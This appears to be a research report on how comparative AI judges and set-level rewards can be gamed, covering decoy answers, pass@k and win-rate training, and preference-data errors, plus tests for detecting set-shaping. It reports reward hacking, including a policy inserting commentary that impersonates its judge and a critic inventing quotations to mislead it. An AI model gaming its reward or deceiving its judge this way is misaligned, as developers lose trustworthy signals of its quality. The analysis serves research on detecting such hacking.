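Set-level credit creates a different problem if the developer rewards the policy for the best answer's share of wins. Three equally good answers each win a third of the time. If the policy replaces two of them with answers that are four units weaker on the Bradley–Terry scale, the remaining good answer wins about 96% of the time. The reward almost triples, although the best answer is no better and the judge satisfies IIA. The share depends on how far an answer leads the others in its set, so a policy that writes the whole set can raise the share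 by making the other answers worse. This result is also derived here.

### Entering several candidates against a rival

Selection can reward a developer for entering extra candidates, even without gradient training. Suppose a developer enters a target and a second candidate against one rival, and profits if either of its entries wins. The target and the rival are equally strong. The table compares using a decoy as the second candidate with using a copy of the target or the rival. As in the earlier example, the decoy raises the target's share to 60%. The joint shares are derived here.

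| Developer's second entry | Target | Rival | Second entry | Developer's joint share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – | 50% |
| Decoy | 60% | 38% | 2% | 62% |
| Copy of the target, judge satisfies IIA | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Copy of the target, judge treats copies as one option | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Copy of the rival, judge treats copies as one option | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

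Under IIA, copying the target works better than adding a decoy. If the judge treats the copies as one option, the decoy works better because copying gains nothing. A real judge may fall between these two cases. If it treats copies as separate options in a fraction w of its verdicts and as one option in the rest, the target and its copy have a joint share of 1/2 + w/6. The decoy then works better than the copy when w is below 0.72.

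Only part of the decoy's gain comes from the context effect. Under IIA, an entry that won 2% of the time would bring the joint share to only 51%, and the context effect adds the other 11 points. Any extra entry with some chance of winning raises its owner's joint share under IIA, so a developer can benefit from entering more candidates even if the judge isn't context-dependent.

Copying the rival can work better than either method if the judge treats copies as one option, because the copy takes half of the rival's support. The developer must know roughly what the rival's answer looks like to copy it. If the even split reflects a difference in taste, the copy also serves people who didn't like the target, so part of the gain may be a real service to users.

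The decoy is the best of these entries if only the target's wins count. If the target has to finish ahead of the rival and the judge treats copies as one option, a copy of the rival is better than the decoy, giving the target odds of 2 instead of 1.58. The copy gives no advantage if the judge satisfies IIA.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses a related problem in systems where several models each propose an answer and a router deploys one. The router scores each candidate separately and turns the scores into probabilities with the logit model's formula, apart from an optional share of random choices. Without random choices, m copies of an answer would beat one equally strong rival m/(m+1) of the time, so nine copies would win 90% of the time.

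Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the model whose answer the router deploys also rewards that model for taking wins from its competitors. In their example, two models both have the correct answer and the router chooses the first 80% of the time. The first model earns an average reward of 0.8, even though users would lose nothing without it because the second would always supply the correct answer. Entering copies of a model exploits this reward, since each copy takes wins from the rival without giving users a better answer.

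### When every candidate belongs to the policy

In best-of-n selection, the policy usually writes all the candidates, so one of its own wins and a decoy can only change which one. The value of that change depends on what the developer rewards.

Suppose draft A is worth 8 points to a user, draft B is worth 6, and the judge picks each half the time. The user receives an average of 7 points. Adding a decoy for A, worth 3 points and with the same effect as before, raises the average to 7.14. A similar decoy for B lowers it to 6.70. If the developer rewards the policy for value to the user, only the decoy for A increases the reward, because it helps an undecided judge choose the better draft. Under IIA, a second copy of A would raise the average further, to 7.33. These averages are this report's own calculations.

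In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) use a verifier to choose among the drafts and a separate reward, which may differ from the verifier's score, to train on the chosen draft. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) also separates the verifier from the reward when it presents the method. If the developer instead used a listwise judge's score as the reward, a decoy that raised the winner's score from 6 to 7 would increase the reward even if the user received exactly the same text.

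*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes PairJudge RM, a system that chooses a draft through a knockout tournament of pairwise contests. Suppose three equally good drafts and one hopeless draft enter. The draft that meets the hopeless one in the first round wins the tournament half the time, and the other two good drafts each win a quarter of the time. If the pairs are drawn at random, each good draft has a one-in-three chance of winning before the draw. A policy could therefore use an easy opponent to favour a particular draft only if it could influence the draw.

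Evolutionary selection works on whole generators instead of individual outputs. Suppose one generator produces three answers that each score 6, while another produces two equally good answers and a decoy that scores 2 but raises the other two scores to 7. Selecting by the best score keeps the second generator, while selecting by the average keeps the first, by 6 to 5.33. Selection by best score can therefore favour generators that still produce decoys, even if each was trained with own-output credit, which works against decoys.

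Selecting by the best score also favours generators whose answers vary more. If quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three answers is on average 0.85 points above the mean. This gain is a real difference in quality. A developer can distinguish it from a decoy effect by comparing the generators' best answers without the other answers each generator produced.

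### What a policy needs to learn the trick

To shape the comparison set, the policy must control more than one candidate. If a judge compares a single output with a reference response that the policy cannot change, the policy can improve its output or fool the judge, but it cannot add a decoy. When all n outputs in a training group come from the policy, it controls the whole comparison set.

Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces, so the policy must also happen to produce an effective decoy. If one output in 10,000 is an effective decoy, only about eight in 10,000 sets of eight outputs will contain one. Ordinary bad answers are more common, but one that is plainly worse than all the others in its set probably doesn't help any of them. The decoy must also raise the set's score enough to be distinguishable from the judge's noise.

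Independent siblings can't agree on which of them will be the decoy. They share the same weights, so the policy can only learn how often to produce one. Return to the sets of three, in which a decoy raises the good answers from 6 to 7. Suppose that a second decoy adds nothing and that three bad answers have a best score of 2. If each output is a decoy with probability p, the expected best score is

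6(1 − p)³ + 21p(1 − p) + 2p³

The score peaks at 6.52, when p is about 0.31. A policy that could place exactly one decoy in every set would score 7, so independent sampling captures about half of the possible gain. At p = 0.31, a third of the sets contain no decoy and 3% contain only decoys. The score rises as soon as p moves above zero, so the policy has an incentive to produce decoys from the start. These figures were calculated for this report.

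Writing all the candidates in one output removes the coordination problem. If a policy puts three drafts in a single response and the developer rewards that response with its best draft's score, training that credits only whole responses rewards the drafts as a set. The policy can write a good draft and then a slightly worse version of it as a decoy. The same opportunity exists when models write in turns. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes systems in which each model reads the earlier models' text before adding its own, and the models receive a joint reward for the result. If a listwise judge scored the texts, a later model could tailor a decoy to an earlier answer.

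Finally, a decoy takes the place of an honest attempt, so it helps only if it adds more than that attempt would have. This threshold falls as the set grows. If quality varies with a standard deviation of one point, a third honest answer raises the expected quality of the best answer by 0.28 points, but an eighth raises it by only 0.07. The threshold is also low when the policy's answers are all nearly the same, because another honest attempt would then add little.

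### Which judges have set-level methods used?

Developers already train models with credit assigned to a set of attempts as a whole, mostly to improve the best attempt. A common target is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. When attempts are scored on a scale rather than marked right or wrong, the equivalent is the expected best score among k attempts.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives incorrect answers some credit by design. If one of eight answers is correct and the target is pass@4, the correct answer receives a credit of 0.50 and each incorrect one receives 0.21, before any baseline is subtracted. An incorrect answer gets this credit because some sets of four that contain it also contain the correct answer. The incorrect answer hasn't raised the correct answer's score, and training still favours the correct answer because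 it receives more credit.

This method improves results over several attempts but lowers single-attempt accuracy somewhat. When Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems, changing the target from one attempt to eight raised pass@8 from 37.1% to 42.6% and lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that the pass@k gradient is a reweighted version of the gradient for ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The weights depend on how likely the other attempts are to fail, so a correct answer counts for more on a hard problem.

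In their mathematics experiments, Tang and colleagues used software to check whether each final answer matched the known one. Takashiro and colleagues also used a verifier that checked each answer separately, as did Chow and colleagues, whose training raised the accuracy of Gemma 2B on mathematics problems from 26.8% to 30.8% when the verifier chose among 32 responses. In all these experiments, one answer couldn't change another's score, so the model had no decoy effect to exploit.

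*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rewarding a bad candidate. Its method multiplies the average reward of a set of attempts by a measure of the set's diversity, and gives every attempt the same credit. Suppose diversity is the fraction of attempts that are distinct. Four identical successes have an average reward of 1 and a diversity of 1/4, so they score 0.25. Replacing one success with a different failure gives an average reward of 3/4 and a diversity of 1/2, which raises the score to 0.375. The method then reinforces the failure along with the successes. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because they want the policy to keep exploring strategies that don't work yet. But the failure raises the score through an explicit diversity term and doesn't change how anyone judges the successful attempts.

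Gao and colleagues also reward diversity. In their experiment on open-ended writing, a reward model scored the quality of each answer alone, and the training rule multiplied that score by the answer's average distance from its siblings. None of these experiments trained a policy on the scores of a language model that read the whole set. Gao and colleagues' corrected rule would work with such a judge and give an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. It would therefore reinforce a decoy that raised the set's total score, whereas subtracting the group mean would penalise the decoy for raising its siblings' scores.

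## What has happened when models were trained on comparative verdicts?

Several research groups have trained models on verdicts that compare a policy's own outputs with one another. Each output received credit only for its own result, which discourages decoys but can still reward an output for lowering the others' scores. In the two most direct tests of comparative rewards, comparison made the judge easier to exploit on mathematics problems but made training more stable on images.

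### Pairwise verdicts on mathematics

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces human annotators. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this method at Google DeepMind to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was right. The reward was the fraction of favourable votes.

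Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. The problems had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the judge. They took a drop in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth as a sign of hacking.

In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions that the policy had sampled separately for the same problem, so that a correct solution might stop the judge from believing an incorrect one beside it. The solution the judge picked received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The policy hacked this pairwise judge faster than it hacked a single-solution judge that made the same number of judgments. Kenton and colleagues conclude that pairwise training was more efficient at teaching the policy what the judge preferred, but that the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

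This may be because the judge must often choose between two solutions that are both right or both wrong. If the policy solves 73% of the problems, about the baseline's peak in the main experiments, this will happen with at least 60% of pairs of independent solutions to the same problem. Correctness cannot decide those comparisons, yet one solution still gets 1 and the other 0, so the policy learns from whatever else influenced the judge. A judge that reads the solutions separately can accept both, which gives the policy no reason to favour either. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' earlier finding that rewriting the losing answer flipped about 35% of side-by-side verdicts but only 9% of separate ones.

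The result is weak evidence about the size of the problem because the pairwise test used the full dataset, with no held-out problems. The researchers also did not analyse the solutions in detail, so the test does not show which of the judge's preferences the policy exploited.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the policy learned to lower the other solution's score. In the single-solution baseline, the policy learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and this commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. In a pairwise prompt, similar commentary could praise the policy's own solution or declare the other one wrong. Self-praise is the simpler explanation, because it already worked when no other solution was present. If it is correct, the policy exploited the judge's general preferences rather than the comparison.

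### Win rates among images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Pref-GRPO* with the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The generator produced eight images for each prompt, and a preference model compared every pair. Each image's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won. GRPO then used these rewards to update the generator.

When an image generator was trained on reward models that score one image at a time, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. Training on HPSv2 made images severely oversaturated from about step 160, and training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. Training on win rates from a preference model avoided both faults.

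The improvement could have come from comparing images or from using a better judge. To distinguish between these explanations, Wang and colleagues also calculated win rates from UnifiedReward's separate scores, counting the higher-scoring image as the winner of each contest. Using these win rates substantially reduced the darkening even though the scorer was the same.

The table shows how the trained generators performed. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how faithfully the images follow the prompt, and PickScore is an automatic quality score that was not used in training.

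| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the preference model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

On UniGenBench, a generator trained on the preference model's win rates scored 5.8 points higher than one trained on UnifiedReward scores. Converting the UnifiedReward scores to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of those points, and the rest came with the change of judge. The evidence for reduced hacking comes mainly from looking at the images, because the automatic scores can miss the problem. For example, the generator trained on HPSv2 has a higher PickScore than the original model, even though its images are oversaturated.

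Wang and colleagues trace the hacking to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Similar images get nearly equal scores, so the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages. But GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too. If eight scores are evenly spaced, the best image gets an advantage of 1.53 whether the gaps are one point or a thousandth of a point. It gets the same advantage from win rates.

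When one image scores far above seven others whose scores are close together, its advantage is about 2.65 if computed from scores and 1.53 if computed from win rates. An image that gets a huge score by exploiting a quirk of the scorer therefore gains less with win rates.

Win rates depend on the comparison set. In a group of eight, two images have win rates 1/7 apart if they rank next to each other, but 1 apart if the other six rank between them. This dependence comes from pooling the verdicts, and it does not reward the generator for producing mediocre images, which win less often. The benefit in this experiment came from making the judge's tastes harder to exploit.

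The method also tolerated random errors. Flipping 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46 to 67.92. However, this is little evidence that the method resists hacking, because a policy can exploit a consistent bias but not a random error.

### Why the two results differ

The two tests changed different things. In the same-scorer test, the benefit came from ignoring the size of the score gaps rather than from seeing images side by side, since UnifiedReward never compared two images. In the mathematics experiment, the judge did read the solutions side by side, but the baseline reward was already a fraction between 0 and 1, so switching to pairwise verdicts could do little to limit extreme scores. The switch also gave the judge's preferences more influence.

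The tasks and judges also differed. A mathematics problem has a right answer, so rewarding an elegant solution over a plain one teaches the policy nothing about correctness. For images, appearance is part of what people want, so a preference between two faithful images may be useful information. The mathematics judge was a general model weaker than the policy, while the image experiments used models built to judge images.

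Win rates from the preference model gave the best results, which suggests that real comparison can help with images. But that experiment changed both the judge and the way it read the images. A cleaner experiment would train four policies on one task with one judge. The judge would read outputs either alone or in pairs, and the reward would be either its average score or a win rate. This would separate the effect of comparison from the effect of discarding the score gaps.

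### Language-model judges that read several answers

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, compared pointwise, pairwise and listwise rewards on open-ended requests. In their main pairwise experiment on these requests, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was both policy and judge. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt. The judge read them in pairs, in both orders, and scored each answer from 0 to 10. An answer's reward was its average score across all its comparisons.

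The experiments also included a method that needs fewer comparisons. It picks one of the policy's own answers at random as a pivot, rather than using a reference response, and compares every other answer with it. If a bad pivot raises the other seven scores by the same amount, subtracting the group mean cancels seven-eighths of the increase. The remaining risk is that a pivot favours some answers over others. Listwise judging extends the method to larger sets.

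On difficult prompts, the trained policy's win rate rose as the judge made more judgments. In the other categories, gains mostly levelled off at pairwise judging. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that relative judgments suit tasks with no strict notion of correctness, and they present the result as a benefit of using more computation for evaluation.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from comparing answers, because the methods also call the judge different numbers of times. Judging eight answers separately takes 8 calls, the pivot method takes 14, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. In the full pairwise method, each reward is an average of 14 scores rather than one score, which would reduce noise even if the judge ignored the other answer in each pair. A fair control would score each answer alone seven times, for the same total of 56 calls. The mathematics experiment did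 match the number of judgments, and the pairwise method did worse there.

Pairwise training improved the model's results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4o chooses between a model's answers and fixed reference answers. When the policy reasoned before answering, its win rate rose from 39.2% to 49.2%. Correcting for answer length reduced the gain from 10.0 points to 6.4, which suggests that longer answers account for part of it. When the policy answered without reasoning first, the correction made almost no difference. Because GPT-4o is also a language model, the gains may partly reflect biases it shares with the training judge. They don't show that the policy changed how the training judge scored the other answers in the comparison set.

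In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, the Ranking Reward Model, to read four answers to a prompt together and output their order. The policy wrote eight answers per prompt, which the judge ranked in two groups of four. For open-ended writing, the reward fell in equal steps from 1 for the best rank to 0 for the worst.

Niu and colleagues claim that reading the answers in a shared context ranks them more reliably than sorting separate scores. They tested the method by training Qwen3-1.7B as a writer and evaluating it on WritingBench, where a separate critic model grades the text. When trained with two existing reward models that score answers separately, the writer scored 72.9 and 73.1. Turning the same scores into ranks raised these results to 73.6 and 74.7. With the Ranking Reward Model, the writer scored 81.3.

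In the first improvement, as in the same-scorer test on images, ranks helped even without a new judge. The further gain of 6.6 points is much larger, but shared context is only one possible cause. Niu and colleagues trained the Ranking Reward Model on their own collection of ranked answers, while the other two were existing models trained on different data. To attribute the difference to shared context, Niu and colleagues would need to compare it with a model trained on the same collection to score answers one at a time.

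The advantage nearly disappeared on mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B, a policy trained on ranks from separate scores averaged 31.9% across seven benchmarks, and one trained with the Ranking Reward Model averaged 32.1%. The method for these tasks first ranks correct answers above incorrect ones and then favours shorter correct answers, which leaves less of the ranking to the reward model.

These experiments come closer than the earlier ones to letting a policy shape the comparison set, because the judge reads several of the policy's own answers together. Splitting eight answers into two groups also makes an answer's initial rank depend on which other answers are in its group. With a random split and a consistent judge, the second-best answer ranks first in its group with probability 4/7 and second with probability 3/7. But the policy does not control the split, and a deliberately bad answer would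 receive a low rank. Higher scores on WritingBench could reflect better writing or a style that appeals to both models, so they are not evidence of decoys.

### One inflated score in a group

An output can affect the others in its group even when the judge scores each one alone. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one output gets a higher score than its quality justifies. If seven outputs in a group of eight score 0 and the other gets an inflated score, GRPO gives the inflated output an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the developer then reduces only the inflated output's advantage, the others keep their penalty because the inflated score has already raised the group mean.

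The method scores each output again in a different way and treats an unusually large gap between the scores as a sign of unreliability. Unreliable outputs count for less when the method calculates the group's baseline. In the same example, if the inflated output has a reliability of 0.1, its advantage is at most 0.1 and the penalty on each of the others is at most 0.014.

Tian and colleagues tested this on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each of 16 answers against a checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the same answers without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, was the independent judge of the finished policies. Its score was 0.317 with the method and 0.271 with ordinary GRPO, while the training judge's score was 0.549 with the method and 0.564 with ordinary GRPO. The share of checklist points credited by the training judge but not by the independent judge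 was also lower with the method, at 22.0% compared with 24.6%.

This pattern suggests that the policy relied less on the training judge's mistakes. The method also reduces the inflated answers' own advantages, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the improvement came from protecting the other answers' baseline.

The distortion differs from context dependence in the judge. Removing the inflated output changes the other outputs' advantages but not their raw scores, which would also change if the judge were context-dependent. An inflated output isn't a decoy either, since it has the highest score in the group and makes the other outputs look worse.

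The example also helps explain why ranks reduced hacking. If the seven ordinary scores are close but not equal, one huge score gives all seven nearly the same advantage, about −0.38. With win rates, the second-best output still gets 1.09 and the worst gets −1.53, so the policy continues to learn from the differences between them. However, win rates still put the inflated output first, while a second scorer may reveal that it doesn't deserve first place.

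### A critic that lowers another output's score

The main experiment by Kenton and colleagues was designed to reward one output for lowering another's score. In their debate method, the same policy writes a solution as the solver and then critiques it as the critic. If the judge gives the solver a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r.

Debate reduced reward hacking when critiques had a word limit. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the single-solution baseline and 77.3% for training against the known answers. The judge's verdicts also stayed accurate for longer. Critics often won by pointing out steps the solver had skipped.

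Without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost all problems by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning first and limiting its response to 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and these tactics easily persuaded the judge.

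This shows that training can teach a policy to lower another output's score by misleading the judge. The critique doesn't shape the comparison set, however, because it is not a competing answer and the two roles exist by design. The critic also reads the solution before attacking it, an advantage that ordinary siblings lack. An independently sampled answer can't quote its siblings, although it could include a general warning that other answers are likely to be wrong.

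### How to detect a policy that shapes the set

None of these results shows that a policy learned to write decoys or to lower the scores of competing answers. Benchmark scores and reward curves would not reveal either behavior. To detect them, an experimenter would need to change the answers that an output is compared with during training and see whether the output's score changes.

The test starts with a saved version of the policy and sets of outputs it wrote. The judge scores the best output in each set three times: alone, alongside the other outputs in its set, and alongside replacements that the policy wrote before training. Repeating this at several points in training shows which of the three scores has risen. The table gives the expected pattern for a judge that scores every answer on a fixed scale.

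| What the policy has learned | Scored alone | Among substituted siblings | Among its own siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write better answers, or text that fools the judge anywhere | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| To write text that appeals only in comparison | No change | Rises | Rises |
| To write decoys that help its best answer | No change | No change | Rises |

The first row combines real improvement with ordinary hacking, and only an independent check of quality, such as the known answer to a math problem, can separate them. If the judge only ranks answers, the experimenter can add the same answer to every set and measure how often the best output beats it.

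Detecting outputs that lower the scores of other answers in the set takes a further test, in which the experimenter puts a trained output beside a fixed answer and records the fixed answer's score. A better output may lower that score simply by contrast, so the experimenter repeats the test with an output from before training that scored equally well when judged alone. If the fixed answer scores lower beside the trained output, the policy has learned to make other answers look worse.

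Replacing the current siblings of the policy's best answer with typical outputs from before training tests whether those siblings help it at all. Replacing them with answers that get the same scores when judged alone tests whether the siblings help more than equally weak answers would. The experimenter should also choose the best answer with one round of scoring and measure it with another, because an answer that leads after a single round may have been lucky.

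STAR-GRPO already scores every output twice during training and tracks the difference, so the basic procedure is practical. It applies two scoring methods to the same output, whereas this test would use one judge and change the surrounding answers. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the test would need about 800 sets at each of two stages of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point increase in how much the surrounding answers raise an answer's score.

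## Can the mix of candidates in preference data teach a policy to give worse answers?

A reward model that scores each answer alone can still depend on comparison sets, because developers fit it to choices that people made from sets. Xu and colleagues, who devised the example of the three pet names, show that this can train a policy to write the answers that fewer people want. In their account, people choose sensibly, and no one fools a judge or plants a decoy. The reward model assigns the wrong rewards because it assumes IIA, and the policy then maximises those rewards.

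### Three messages and two kinds of people

Suppose a model writes political commentary. Of its readers, 60% want type 1 and 40% want type 2, and none cares which message of their preferred type they get. Each reader sees two type-1 messages and one type-2 message and picks one. The type-1 readers split evenly, so each type-1 message gets 30% of the picks and the type-2 message gets 40%.

The usual reward model is a logit model. To match these shares, its scores r for the two types must satisfy

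r_2 − r_1 = ln(0.4 / 0.3) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

The model therefore rates type 2 higher. It predicts that a type-2 message would beat a type-1 message 57% of the time, but the true rate is 40%.

If the readers keep the same preferences but see only one message of each type, the error disappears. Type 1's share is now 0.6 and type 2's is 0.4, so r_2 − r_1 = ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41, and type 1 scores higher.

A gap of 0.29 can be enough to switch the policy almost completely from type 1 to type 2. RLHF usually penalises a policy for moving away from the model it started as. In Xu and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the odds of type 1 over type 2 by e^((r_1 − r_2)N/β), where N is the number of choices in the dataset and β is the weight of the penalty. With 100 choices and β = 1, a gap of 0.29 in favour of type 2 shrinks those odds by a factor of about e^29. A much stronger penalty would make the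 shift smaller, but it would still be in the wrong direction.

### When a majority loses

Real sets vary in their mix. Xu and colleagues assume that the starting model samples n candidates independently and that a share z of its output is type 1. They prove that, with three or more candidates and enough data, the trained policy almost never writes type 1 if the share of people who prefer it is below

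F(z) = (z − z^n) / (1 − z^n − (1 − z)^n)

F is the average share of type 1 among the candidates in mixed sets, which contain both types. A reward model that gave both types the same score would predict that people pick every candidate in a set equally often, and so pick type 1 in a fraction F of the mixed sets. If people pick type 1 less often than that, the model fits the data better with a lower score for type 1. The table shows how much support type 1 needs.

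| Type 1's share of candidates | Sets of 2 | Sets of 3 | Sets of 4 | Sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| 90% | 50% | 63% | 71% | 82% |

Pairs are safe because a mixed pair always has one candidate of each type. When 80% of candidates are type 1, a 60% majority is exactly at the threshold in sets of three and loses in sets of four. About 70% of mixed sets of four contain three type-1 messages and one type-2 message. The type-2 message gets the support of the whole 40% minority, while the three type-1 messages split the 60% majority and get 20% each.

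The threshold stays below (n − 1)/n, so a majority above 75% always wins in sets of four. A smaller majority can go from winning to losing when the starting model improves. For example, if a developer improves the model so that it writes type 1 90% of the time instead of 60%, the threshold in sets of four rises from 56% to 71%, and a 60% majority is no longer enough to win.

Xu and colleagues also simulated the process with a 60% majority and a starting model that wrote type 1 80% of the time. The policy consistently wrote type 1 after training on enough pairs, but type 2 after training on larger comparison sets. The same happened with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without building a separate reward model.

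### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

To see whether a neural reward model makes the same mistake, Xu and colleagues collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, and GPT-4 added some background. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, instructing it to look for a concise answer in 30% of cases and an informative one in the other 70%.

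They built two training sets of 800 queries each. One paired a GPT-3.5 answer with a GPT-4 answer for each query, and the other paired one GPT-3.5 answer with three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both. They then trained a small language model, PaLM 2 XXS, as the reward model and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. Its preference matched the annotator's choice around 70% of the time after training on pairs, but less than 50% after training on sets of four.

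The drop occurs because three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. GPT-4 would have needed more than 75% of the choices to score higher.

This shows that the error still occurs in a real neural network, but not how often ordinary preference data produce it. Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say others gave similar results. They also chose the one-against-three mix, and annotators told to value one of two qualities behave much like the two types of people in the theory.

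Real people may treat three similar answers as partly separate options. Suppose a fraction w of choices follow IIA and the rest treat the GPT-4 answers as one option. GPT-4's joint share is then 0.70 + 0.175w, which exceeds 75% when w is above 0.29. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the reward model ranks the two systems wrongly only if at least 71% of choices treat the similar answers as one.

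### Favourites, rankings and pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices, but they don't test this. The conversion doesn't help if each pair consists of the chosen message and a rejected one. In the three-message example, a reader who picks type 1 produces one win over type 2, and a reader who picks type 2 produces two wins over type 1. Type 1 therefore wins 0.6/1.4, or 43%, of the pairs that compare the two types, the same wrong answer as before. The threshold is again F for sets of any size.

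Full rankings contain more information. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best candidate, then the best of those left, and so on. The table applies several methods to the three-message example. Only the top two rows come from Xu and colleagues' analysis. The rest follow from the same assumptions if readers randomly order messages they like equally.

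| What annotators provide | Fitting method | Predicted win rate of type 1 over type 2 | Support type 1 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a pair | Bradley–Terry | 60% | 50% |
| Favourite of three | One choice from the whole set | 43% | 67% |
| Favourite of three | Winner against each loser | 43% | 67% |
| Ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 67% | 44% |
| Ranking of three | Every pair in the ranking | 60% | 50% |

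The original mistake recurs at the first step of the Plackett–Luce model. At the second step, readers who picked one type-1 message always prefer the other to type 2, which overcorrects for that mistake. A type with 45% support could then get the higher score if two of the three messages are of that type. So the bias can go in either direction, and with full rankings it favors the type with more messages.

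Reward models are still typically trained on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this kind of model as the canonical one. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) both call listwise reward models a natural fit for GRPO, which already samples several answers per prompt. Ranking five answers is also quicker than labelling all ten pairs. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a Plackett–Luce reward model to rankings of language-model responses. Reward models fitted to rankings avoid the error that comes from using only the favourite answers, though they could still overcorrect.

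*STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, comes closer to the case that Xu and colleagues warn about. Its DPO loss compares one preferred response with several rejected ones, and has the same form as the loss in their proof. The danger depends on where the preferences come from, because if everyone agrees on which response follows the instructions, there is no minority preference for the loss to overweight.

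### What pairs leave out

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out that Xu and colleagues assume only two types of people and focus mainly on three-way choices. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with three types of people, adding an exact copy of one option can change which option gets the highest reward even when every comparison is a pair. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF chose the majority's favourite from two options but not when a third was available. Using pairs therefore removes the error in the two-type case but doesn't make a reward model independent of which candidates are included.

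Pairwise comparisons also lack the information needed to detect the problem. Among "dog", "cat" and "feline", every pair splits 50–50. Three unrelated, equally popular pets would produce the same splits, so only a three-way choice can distinguish the two cases.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for the correlated probit, a model without IIA. In this model, each option's appeal varies from person to person, and people who like one option may also tend to like another. Infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise data, but best-of-three choices determine the pattern uniquely. Their remedy is to keep the larger sets and drop IIA. They report that this improved predictions of individual preferences on several real-world datasets. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly states that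 identifying hidden groups of annotators requires rankings of at least three responses.

Some developers already collect such choices from people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built a public dataset in which 3,603 annotators chose their favourite of four answers. Before collecting it, they found that ordinary sampling produced an answer expressing traditional values in 15% of sets of four, averaged over the models they tested. If that rate held for every prompt, about 4% of answers would be traditional, and the other answers would need 73% support to earn the higher reward under Xu and colleagues' formula.

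Zhang and colleagues were worried instead that a model cannot learn to serve a preference that the candidates never express. They asked one model to write varied answers together, which raised the figure from 15% to 60%. More balanced sets should also reduce the error described here. In the two-type case, a set with equal numbers of each type has a threshold of 50%, whatever its size. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit comments, takes the related precaution of rejecting candidates that are too similar to others in their set.

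### One idea, many wordings

Xu and colleagues describe a separate failure that appears even when only two candidates are compared. Inclusive learning aims to reproduce the range of people's preferences instead of maximising reward. It uses the policy as its own reward model, and a message's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy writes exactly that message.

Suppose again that 60% of people prefer type 1. To match their choices between pairs, the policy must make each type-1 message 1.5 times as likely as each type-2 message. If there are ten messages of each type, the policy writes type 1 60% of the time, as intended. If there are ten type-1 messages and m type-2 messages, type 1's share is

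15 / (15 + m)

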